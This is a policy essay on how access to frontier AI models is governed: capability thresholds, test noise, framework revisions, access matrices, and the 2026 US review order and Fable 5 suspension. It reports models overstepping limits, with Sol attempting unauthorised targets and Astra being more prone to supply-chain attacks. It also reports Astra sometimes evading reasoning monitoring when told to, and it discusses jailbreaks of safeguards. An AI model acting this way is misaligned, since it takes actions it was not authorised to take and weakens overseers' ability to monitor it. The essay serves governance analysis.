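A capability threshold can fail to reflect this difference. Suppose two models are equally good at finding software flaws, and each receives 10,000 tasks in which the quickest solution requires breaking a rule. If one breaks the rule 1% of the time and the other 10%, the first will take 100 unauthorised actions and the second 1,000, but both would get the same score on a test of finding flaws. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned models at the High and Critical cyber levels, but it defines those levels only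 by what a model can do.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. OpenAI's decisions about two Astra models support his concern. It decided that a model above its highest cyber threshold was safe enough for the public, and that the next version was not. Both decisions may have been right, but outsiders could not have predicted either from the threshold.

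### Why set limits in advance?

The best reason for fixed limits is that a company can write them before it has a product they would restrict. When OpenAI published its definition of Critical in April 2025, it had no model at that level. Sixteen months later, it had a flagship model, Astra, close to release and a strong commercial reason to rate it only High. But Astra had broken into a well-protected browser, and the old definition would have made a High rating hard to justify.

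The threshold probably explains only part of OpenAI's caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for strengthening safeguards. The company might have delayed some of the work after such an embarrassing incident even without a threshold.

A published limit also gives outsiders something to check. An independent laboratory with enough access could test whether a model develops zero-day exploits without human help, but it could do little to verify a promise to release models whenever the benefits exceed the risks. Laws can make published rules somewhat more binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, describes how the company intends to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

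But outside checks are still weak. The Michael Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI's disclosures about Astra but objects that OpenAI set the threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment. It wants a public registry of models that have crossed important thresholds, with the evidence for each classification. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the company's framework as too dependent on internal judgement.

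Finally, a fixed limit can stop a series of small increases in risk from passing unnoticed. For its High threshold in biology, for example, OpenAI compares every model with the tools available in 2021, so a model's help still counts even if earlier models already gave it. But the Safety Advisory Group can consider rivals' models when deciding which safeguards are sufficient, so the standard for safeguards can still drift.

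### When a 48% model reaches a 50% limit

A fixed limit is only as reliable as the test behind it. Suppose a developer restricts any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 48% should fall just below the limit, but it will solve 50 or more by luck about 38% of the time.

The calculation treats each of the 100 tasks as an independent trial with a 48% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 48, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 5. The limit of 50 is therefore less than half a standard deviation above the expected number. The next table shows how the errors change with the number of tasks.

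| Tasks in the test | Chance that a 48% model reaches the limit | Chance that a 52% model stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52% | 34% |
| 100 | 38% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 2% |

Good tasks take experts a long time to write, so tests with thousands of them are rare. OpenAI's newer exploit test for Astra had 20 tasks. Tasks also tend to resemble one another. A tester may learn less from ten flaws in the same browser than from ten flaws in unrelated programs, so a test with 100 tasks can be as noisy as a smaller one.

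A company can exploit this noise if it can repeat the test. If it tests a 52% model on three independent sets of 100 tasks and reports only the lowest score, that score has a 67% chance of being below the limit. A rule requiring the company to publish every result, or to say in advance how it would combine them, would prevent this.

Adding tasks to a test does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model may know the answers from its training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. It may also do badly because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

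Good tests can also rank the same models differently. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of the tests in which it was told to develop exploits, and Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, also using simulations, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it depends on. Both results can be correct because a model may stay within boundaries in one situation and cross them in another, but someone who read only one would get a misleading picture of Astra.

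Test results are still useful. If a model solves 95 of the 100 tasks, chance can't plausibly explain why it scored above a 50% limit. Noise matters most for models close to the limit, and developers release new models so often that some are bound to be close to it.

### Ability is only part of the danger

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High cyber threshold requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might make human attackers much more dangerous before it can carry out a whole attack itself. A company that looks only at automation would classify such a model too low.

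According to the same commentary, biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a model is available only through an API, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happened, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is less reassuring for a model that can find hundreds of flaws in a few days, since the first serious attack might already be large. But the general point is right, and it fits Tse and colleagues' advice to set lower capability limits for open models.

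OpenAI's framework partly deals with this by requiring a new assessment when the company significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. The rule is valuable because the old safety case may have depended on controls that the new access removes.

Limits also become outdated. OpenAI measures its High threshold for AI self-improvement against how productive its researchers were in 2024. As the company's researchers rely on AI for more of their work, it becomes harder to say how they would have worked without it. Similarly, the 2021 baseline for biology works well for measuring how much all AI progress since then has helped novices, but poorly for measuring how much one more release would add.

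### Have the limits stayed fixed?

Developers have revised their limits often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, or about one revision every eight months. In the 2025 version of its limits, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further study.

Some revisions make a framework stricter or more useful. The critique of Google DeepMind's version 3.1 calls it better overall, particularly because it raises a security standard and adds a new kind of capability level. Other revisions narrow what a company has promised. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.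 The capability threshold did not change, but the safeguards it required became weaker.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

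OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse OpenAI's model and its safeguards stop 99% of them, while a rival's safeguards would stop only 80%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop 85%, 150 people would succeed with its model instead of 10. This would add little harm if nearly all of the additional 140 would otherwise have succeeded with the rival's model, but a lot if most of them had no access to it. The condition about overall risk is therefore essential, because without it the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum standard for everyone else.

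Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years of use, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

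*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". It pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the old policy was unbreakable, but it also weakens the main argument for fixed limits, because they are supposed to withstand pressures such as competition.

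GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. It predicts that the roadmap and Risk Reports will make Anthropic more transparent, though they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything to compensate.

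The argument from honesty is strong if Anthropic could not have kept its promise. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a promise has become impossible to keep or only difficult. Even a promise that a company may eventually break can be useful, because breaking it attracts attention and the company has to explain itself. A developer could keep some of this benefit and still revise its rules if it gave several months' notice and judged any model already under assessment by the old rules.

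### Limits that trigger a review

A fixed limit can require the developer to stop and investigate without itself determining who gets access. The level of access then depends on the evidence. This works better when tests are noisy, because the developer can set the limit low without automatically restricting every model that reaches it.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve half of the hacking tasks. If the developer starts a review only at 50 successes out of 100, it will miss a model with a true success rate of 50% about 46% of the time. If it starts a review at 40, it will miss that model only about 2% of the time, but it will also review a harmless model with a true rate of 35% about one time in six. That rate of false alarms is reasonable if a review takes a couple of weeks, but high if reaching the limit means an automatic ban.

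The review would cover what the capability test does not measure, such as how well the safeguards work and whether the model stays within its instructions. The next table gives a hypothetical policy for a model that has reached the cybersecurity limit.

| What the review finds | Access |
|---|---|
| Skilled testers cannot reliably get past the safeguards, and the model stays within its authorised scope | The public gets the model with its safeguards; vetted defenders get looser ones |
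| Skilled testers can reliably get past the safeguards, but the model stays within scope | Vetted defenders only |
| The model often exceeds its authorised scope | A few of the developer's staff, in an isolated environment |
| The evidence is unclear, or the review is unfinished | No wider access than before the review |

The same test score can lead to any of these results. The last row matters because a company under pressure to launch has little reason to finish a review that might go badly. Holding access at its current level until the review is complete gives the company a reason to carry it out properly.

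OpenAI's framework already works partly this way. When a model scores high enough to suggest it may have crossed a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research, recommend release, or propose different conditions for release. The framework is less definite about what evidence should lead to which decision. According to the critical commentary on it, OpenAI does not make clear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse have to provide.

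The evidence on Astra shows how much room for judgement this leaves. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also had filters and monitoring to catch some of Astra's remaining 8.5%. But its safety overview reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade this monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. On this evidence, a cautious reviewer could have recommended a smaller release, while a more confident one could have pointed to Astra's better behaviour in most other tests.

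On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a similar combination of limits and evidence for the whole industry. The proposal concerns how capable models should become, but the same approach could apply to access. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The proposal would also limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and those limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the evidence to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, an area in which Astra had become worse.

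OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. Developers can calculate perplexity over a large amount of text with little compute, so the result is less noisy than a score on a test with 100 tasks. But it depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common method to compare their models. Perplexity also does not show whether a model is better at poetry or at breaking into computers. It could help decide when to hold a review, but it would be a poor guide to who should get access afterwards.

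The review is still open to the pressures that fixed limits were supposed to resist. A company can review every model that reaches the limit and still approve every release. Kembery and Reed's Responsible Access Policies would make this harder by having companies publish their procedure for access decisions. Even then, if the company chooses the reviewers, interprets the evidence and can overrule the result, the limit guarantees only that someone there will consider whether to release the model.

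## Who should set the level, and by what method?

A developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else, but it profits from selling access and doesn't bear all the harm. Other people know things the developer doesn't, and they have their own interests.

| Group | What they know best | What they can gain | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Internal test results; how customers use the model | Sales and feedback | Trade secrets; their reputation after an incident |
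| Outside evaluators | How to find failures the developer missed | Better evidence; paid work | Future access, if the developer dislikes their findings |
| Customers | Which tasks need the model; which refusals are mistakes | Cheaper or better work | Products built on access that the developer withdraws |
| Governments | Intelligence about criminals and foreign states | Stronger defences | Security, if access is too wide; useful technology, if it is too narrow |
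| Researchers | Which experiments need deeper access | Discoveries | The ability to repeat their experiments |
| People outside the process | How misuse or a lack of access affects them | Better services from organisations that use the model | Money, privacy or safety |

A group that tests a model may also have other uses for it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has a key part in the government's voluntary testing of models. The agency also protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, so it has uses for a powerful hacking model beyond testing its safety. Its advice about who else should have a model may be well informed, but the agency has its own interest in the decision.

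People with no part in deciding how much access to grant are the easiest to forget. When a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, its patients have no contract with the model's developer and never agreed to the risk. That is true whether the attacker used the model or the hospital was denied a model that could have prevented the attack.

### A matrix of groups and access styles

Kembery and Reed propose Responsible Access Policies, under which developers would judge each combination of user group and access style separately. The developer would record its conclusions in an Access Assessment Matrix, giving each cell one of three ratings: strong evidence that the access would be safe and beneficial, a need for more research, or evidence suggesting that the harm might outweigh the benefits. Here is an invented example for a model that writes software.

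| Group | Chat | Sampling through an API | Fine-tuning through an API | Downloading the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Grant | Grant | Grant | Research further |
| Trusted auditors | Grant | Grant | Grant | Research further |
| Academic researchers | Grant | Grant | Research further | Refuse |
| The public | Grant | Research further | Refuse | Refuse |

To fill in a cell, the developer tests what the model can do with that style of access, then estimates the group's skill, time, money and likely purposes. For example, it may find that fine-tuning makes the model much better at writing attacks, but that few of the academics who want fine-tuning have any use for this ability. Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial through a secure, closely monitored API.

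The developer also commits to a procedure for granting or revoking each kind of access. In the example, it might promise to open fine-tuning to academics if three months of trials produce no serious misuse, and to revoke that access if someone uses it to remove the model's safeguards. Kembery and Reed want the developer to name the people responsible for each decision and record what would change the decision. They propose a detailed internal policy, a shorter public version and a brief memo for governments.

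Granting access in one cell of the matrix can also open up another, because an auditor could leak the weights to the public, and some kinds of access reveal other parts of the model. After judging the cells one at a time, the developer should therefore check the whole matrix for such leaks.

Kembery and Reed did not try their procedure on a real model. OpenAI's Daybreak rules resemble the procedure in setting different permissions for different groups of cyber customers. But the permissions are only the procedure's end result, and outsiders also need the evidence behind them to judge whether they are right. Kembery and Reed recognise that a policy which developers publish but don't properly apply could reduce support for legislation without improving access decisions.

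### How a taskforce rated the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, convened a taskforce to study access for outside evaluators. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on the risks of outside evaluation, how those risks depend on the type of access, and ways to reduce them. Participants commented on drafts between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), in early 2026. The paper counts 39 experts in all, from AI companies, evaluation groups, cybersecurity, government and civil society.

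The result was an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. The table below is based on its row for queries to a closed model. The last column gives some of the safeguards the taskforce recommends for each risk.

| Risk | Rating | How it could happen | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone trains a copy on the model's answers | Log and review evaluators' sessions |
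| Reconstructing its abilities | Low | Systematic questions reveal what the model can do | Limit the interface to the agreed task |
| Altering the model | Not applicable | | |
| Jailbreaks | High | Someone learns from the model's refusals how to get past them | Limit the testing period; agree on how to disclose flaws |
| Use in attacks | Medium | A dangerous jailbreak spreads | Vet evaluators; require them to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
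| Accidental exposure | Low | An evaluator unintentionally reveals a weakness | Train staff; require incident reports |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | An evaluator's login leaks | Use hardware security keys |
| Access that lasts too long | Medium | An account still works after the evaluation | Make logins expire automatically |

"High" means the access is a main route to the threat, and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly or a little. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Theft of a whole model could do far more damage than a single jailbreak, even though theft is rated lower in this row.

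The jailbreak rating is also a poor reason to refuse an evaluator access. Developers often want evaluators to find jailbreaks, and if the model is already on sale, every customer can look for them too. Access adds more risk when the evaluator gets an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards.

The matrix is more useful for choosing safeguards than for choosing a level of access. It has no column for what an evaluator could discover, so a developer that relied on it alone would have many reasons to restrict access and none to widen it. Elsewhere in the paper, Hurel and colleagues do argue strongly for outside evaluation. They call the ratings indicative and want developers and evaluators to revise them as evidence accumulates, though they don't set a date for the next revision.

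Google supported the project financially or otherwise, though the paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Google develops closed models and has an interest in how much access evaluators can demand. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it is a reason for people without ties to a developer to repeat the exercise. The taskforce dealt only with evaluators and relied on specialists, so a similar process for setting the access of ordinary customers and the public would also need to include those groups.

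### Comments, interviews and review boards

Public consultation can reach people a taskforce would not invite. A government agency publishes questions, accepts written answers for a fixed period, and explains its conclusions. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public on open-weight models and received 332 comments. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

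A consultation is a good way to find arguments and uses that officials have overlooked, but a poor way to measure public opinion, because people choose whether to reply and large companies can pay staff to do it. If 300 comments make the same argument, the agency learns the argument and that at least 300 people were willing to send it. The agency would need to survey a representative sample to find out how many people agree.

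Interviews, like those Bucknall and Trager held with researchers, allow follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. For example, a customer who asks for the weights may need only a model that doesn't change for two years. An interviewer typically asks everyone the same main questions and compares the answers by topic. Interviews also let people speak confidentially, which matters to evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill. But the interviewer chooses whom to ask, and outsiders can't easily check confidential answers.

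An independent review board can go further and change a decision. Facebook's Oversight Board is an example, although it deals with access to a social network, not to AI models. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021 and referred the case to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook had no clear standard for an indefinite penalty, and gave the company six months to reconsider. Facebook then set the suspension at two years, after which it would reassess the risk.

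A board for model access could work in a similar way, with power to confirm a restriction but require an end date and better reasons. It would need technical staff and permission to see confidential test results. It would also need to act faster than Facebook's board did, since a model may be out of date after four months. A developer that pays for the board should commit the money in advance so that it can't punish the board for an unwelcome decision.

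### When people weigh the same facts differently

People can use any of these methods and still disagree about what matters most. Weighted scoring makes these disagreements explicit. Participants score each option on several criteria, decide how much each criterion should count, multiply each score by its weight, and add up the results.

In this invented example, a group chooses between broad access to a model and access for vetted users only. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better.

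| | Usefulness | Safety | Equal access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | | | | |
| Broad access | 8 | 4 | 8 | |
| Vetted access | 5 | 8 | 3 | |
| **Small businesses' weights** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Broad access | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | **6.8** |
| Vetted access | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| **Hospitals' weights** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| Broad access | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Vetted access | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.3 | **6.9** |

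The small businesses and the hospitals agree on every score but prefer different options because the hospitals give safety much more weight. More testing would not settle the disagreement unless it changed the scores. Broad access wins if the weight on safety is below about 0.43, and vetted access wins if it is above about 0.56, however the remaining weight is divided. The two sides can now see that they disagree about whether safety should count for roughly half of the decision.

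Scoring does not show them who is right. Averaging their weights gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and vetted access wins by 6.1 to 6.0. But if the small businesses count for 60% of the average because there are more of them, broad access wins by about 6.2 to 5.9. The result depends on how much influence each side has, which is itself a question of fairness. Participants who understand this also have a reason to exaggerate their weights.

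The exercise can still show which new facts would matter. For example, if better safeguards raised the safety score of broad access from 4 to 7, the hospitals would switch to preferring broad access (7.3 to 6.9). It can also encourage people to look for a better option. Suppose the developer offered everyone a model with strong safeguards and gave vetted users looser ones. If this option scored 7 on all three criteria, its total would be 7 with any weights, and both sides would prefer it to their original choice.

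Adding up scores has a more serious weakness when one outcome could be catastrophic. An option that scored 10 for usefulness, 1 for safety and 10 for equal access would get 7.3 with the small businesses' weights and beat every other option. The group should agree on a minimum safety score before it starts and reject any option below it. This minimum acts as a risk limit, so even a method built for compromise may need a fixed threshold.

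### The US order of 2 June 2026

By the summer of 2026, the US government had a way to examine models before release. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies made voluntary agreements in May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

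President Trump then signed an executive order that gave the security agencies a larger part. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials had 60 days to do the following:

1. Develop a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
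2. Design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Include a way for the government and developers to choose together which partners get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside partners get the model, not just before the public does. The order also rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence for new models.

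Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and that one early version would have made the review mandatory. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected to the government's part in choosing partners because officials could use it against companies they were in conflict with. In one such conflict earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was suing.

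The order combines a threshold with case-by-case decisions, much as companies do with their own capability thresholds. A score on the classified tests determines which models qualify for review, and officials and the developer then discuss who should have access to them. But outsiders can't check the score, the threshold or the reasons for choosing one partner over another.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

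Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company shut both models down for everyone to be sure of complying.

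The directive rested on export-control law, and a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of these powers to restrict a specific frontier model on national security grounds. The order signed ten days earlier had provided for a voluntary system but left the government's other powers in place, so a developer could take part in the voluntary review and still lose the right to serve much of its market overnight.

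The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and no one had found a universal jailbreak.

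This is an argument from marginal risk, and a good one if the facts are right. But a technique that finds only minor flaws in a demonstration on one program could still find serious flaws in another. The government may also have known something about attackers that it couldn't reveal. Outsiders couldn't tell, because they had seen neither the letter nor the demonstration.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the decision implied. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* quotes the company's view that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. If, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, a rule that tolerated none would amount to a ban. A workable rule would have to specify how reliable a jailbreak must be, and how much it must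 add to what attackers can already do, to justify a recall.

Nationality was a poor way to define the access group. The directive would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable while excluding a British engineer at Anthropic who worked on its safeguards. As worded, it also excluded non-American staff at the British institute that had tested the model. Anthropic apparently couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all. Business customers would have had the same difficulty, because their internal tools may automatically pass requests from foreign employees to a model.

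The shutdown affected people who had no part in the dispute. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that existing Fable sessions ended with an error and that developers' requests to the model failed. Anthropic moved new sessions to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the interruption had affected customers in Britain as well as the US and raised the question of technological sovereignty, meaning how far a country should depend on technology that another government can switch off.

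According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding in a public post and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Access returned partially, then fully, and by October customers were using Fable and Mythos models again.

The restoration shows that access through a developer's servers can be turned back on as well as off, but it doesn't show whether the suspension was a mistake. Officials might have overreacted to a minor flaw, or a short pause to investigate a flaw might have been reasonable. Without published reasons, other developers have little guidance about what would lead to the next suspension.

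### A review framework that few people have read

The government finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided to keep it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Officials were already choosing partners well before the framework was complete. Within two weeks of the Fable directive, they had approved the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

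The government is justified in keeping its tests classified. If it published them, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers might learn which abilities worry officials most. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. The government could publish who makes each decision, how long it takes and how a developer can object, without revealing any test questions.

The secrecy may also weaken the framework itself. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes an industry worry that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the rules were large and open-source developers were largely left out. These developers especially need clear rules because they can't withdraw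 a model's weights after publishing them.

In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework and make the process of developing it transparent (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had not released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had filed a records request and a lawsuit, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) judged that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". In early December there was still no sign of a full public version.

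CAISI, the body best placed to publish test results, has become less open. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

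The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is separate from this framework. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is one page long. Trump followed it in October with a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These deadlines are easier to check than a promise to act responsibly, but they concern how companies supervise their models and do not settle who may use a model or who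 can challenge that decision.

### What a continuing process needs

If developers and governments keep changing access, other people need to be able to predict and challenge the changes. Each restriction should expire on its review date unless someone renews it and explains why. Suppose a suspension costs users $10 million a day, and a newly discovered jailbreak would, if serious, cause $200 million of extra harm a day. Suspending access is then worthwhile if the probability that the jailbreak is serious is above 5%. Officials who initially estimate 20% are right to suspend access at once. If three days of testing lower their estimate to 2%, they should restore access, but they may not notice this if nobody has to review the evidence.

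Some events should prompt a review of the access level before the next scheduled date. The developer can list these triggers in advance, such as a jailbreak that works on most of a set of unfamiliar tasks, the theft of an approved account, or the release of an open model with similar abilities. The release of such a model would normally be a reason to widen access, and a list that contains only reasons to restrict access will tend to narrow it over time. Each trigger should be something that people outside the company can also observe.

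Publishing the reasons for an access decision lets others find mistakes in it. After the Fable directive, the government could have named the kind of harm it feared and the evidence that would lift the suspension, while keeping the jailbreak secret. Reviewers with security clearance could have examined the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept what AI produces entirely on "institutional faith". That argument also applies to decisions about who may use AI.

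People who lose access also need a way to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The June order gives companies and users no right they could enforce against the government in court, and a researcher whom a developer refuses can usually only ask the same developer again. An appeal body needs a deadline, access to the evidence, and the power to restore access during a case if the risk is low. It should also hear complaints that access is too broad. A hospital that expects attacks enabled by a newly released model has as much at stake as a company that can't get the model, but normally only people who were refused access can appeal.

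The notice people should get depends on the reason for the change. A developer that retires a fine-tuning service because few customers use it can give them six months to move. In an emergency it may have to cut off access immediately, since a week's warning would give attackers another week to use the model as much as they can. Even then it can tell customers which model will replace the old one, as Anthropic did in June, let them retrieve their work, and say when it will next review the decision.
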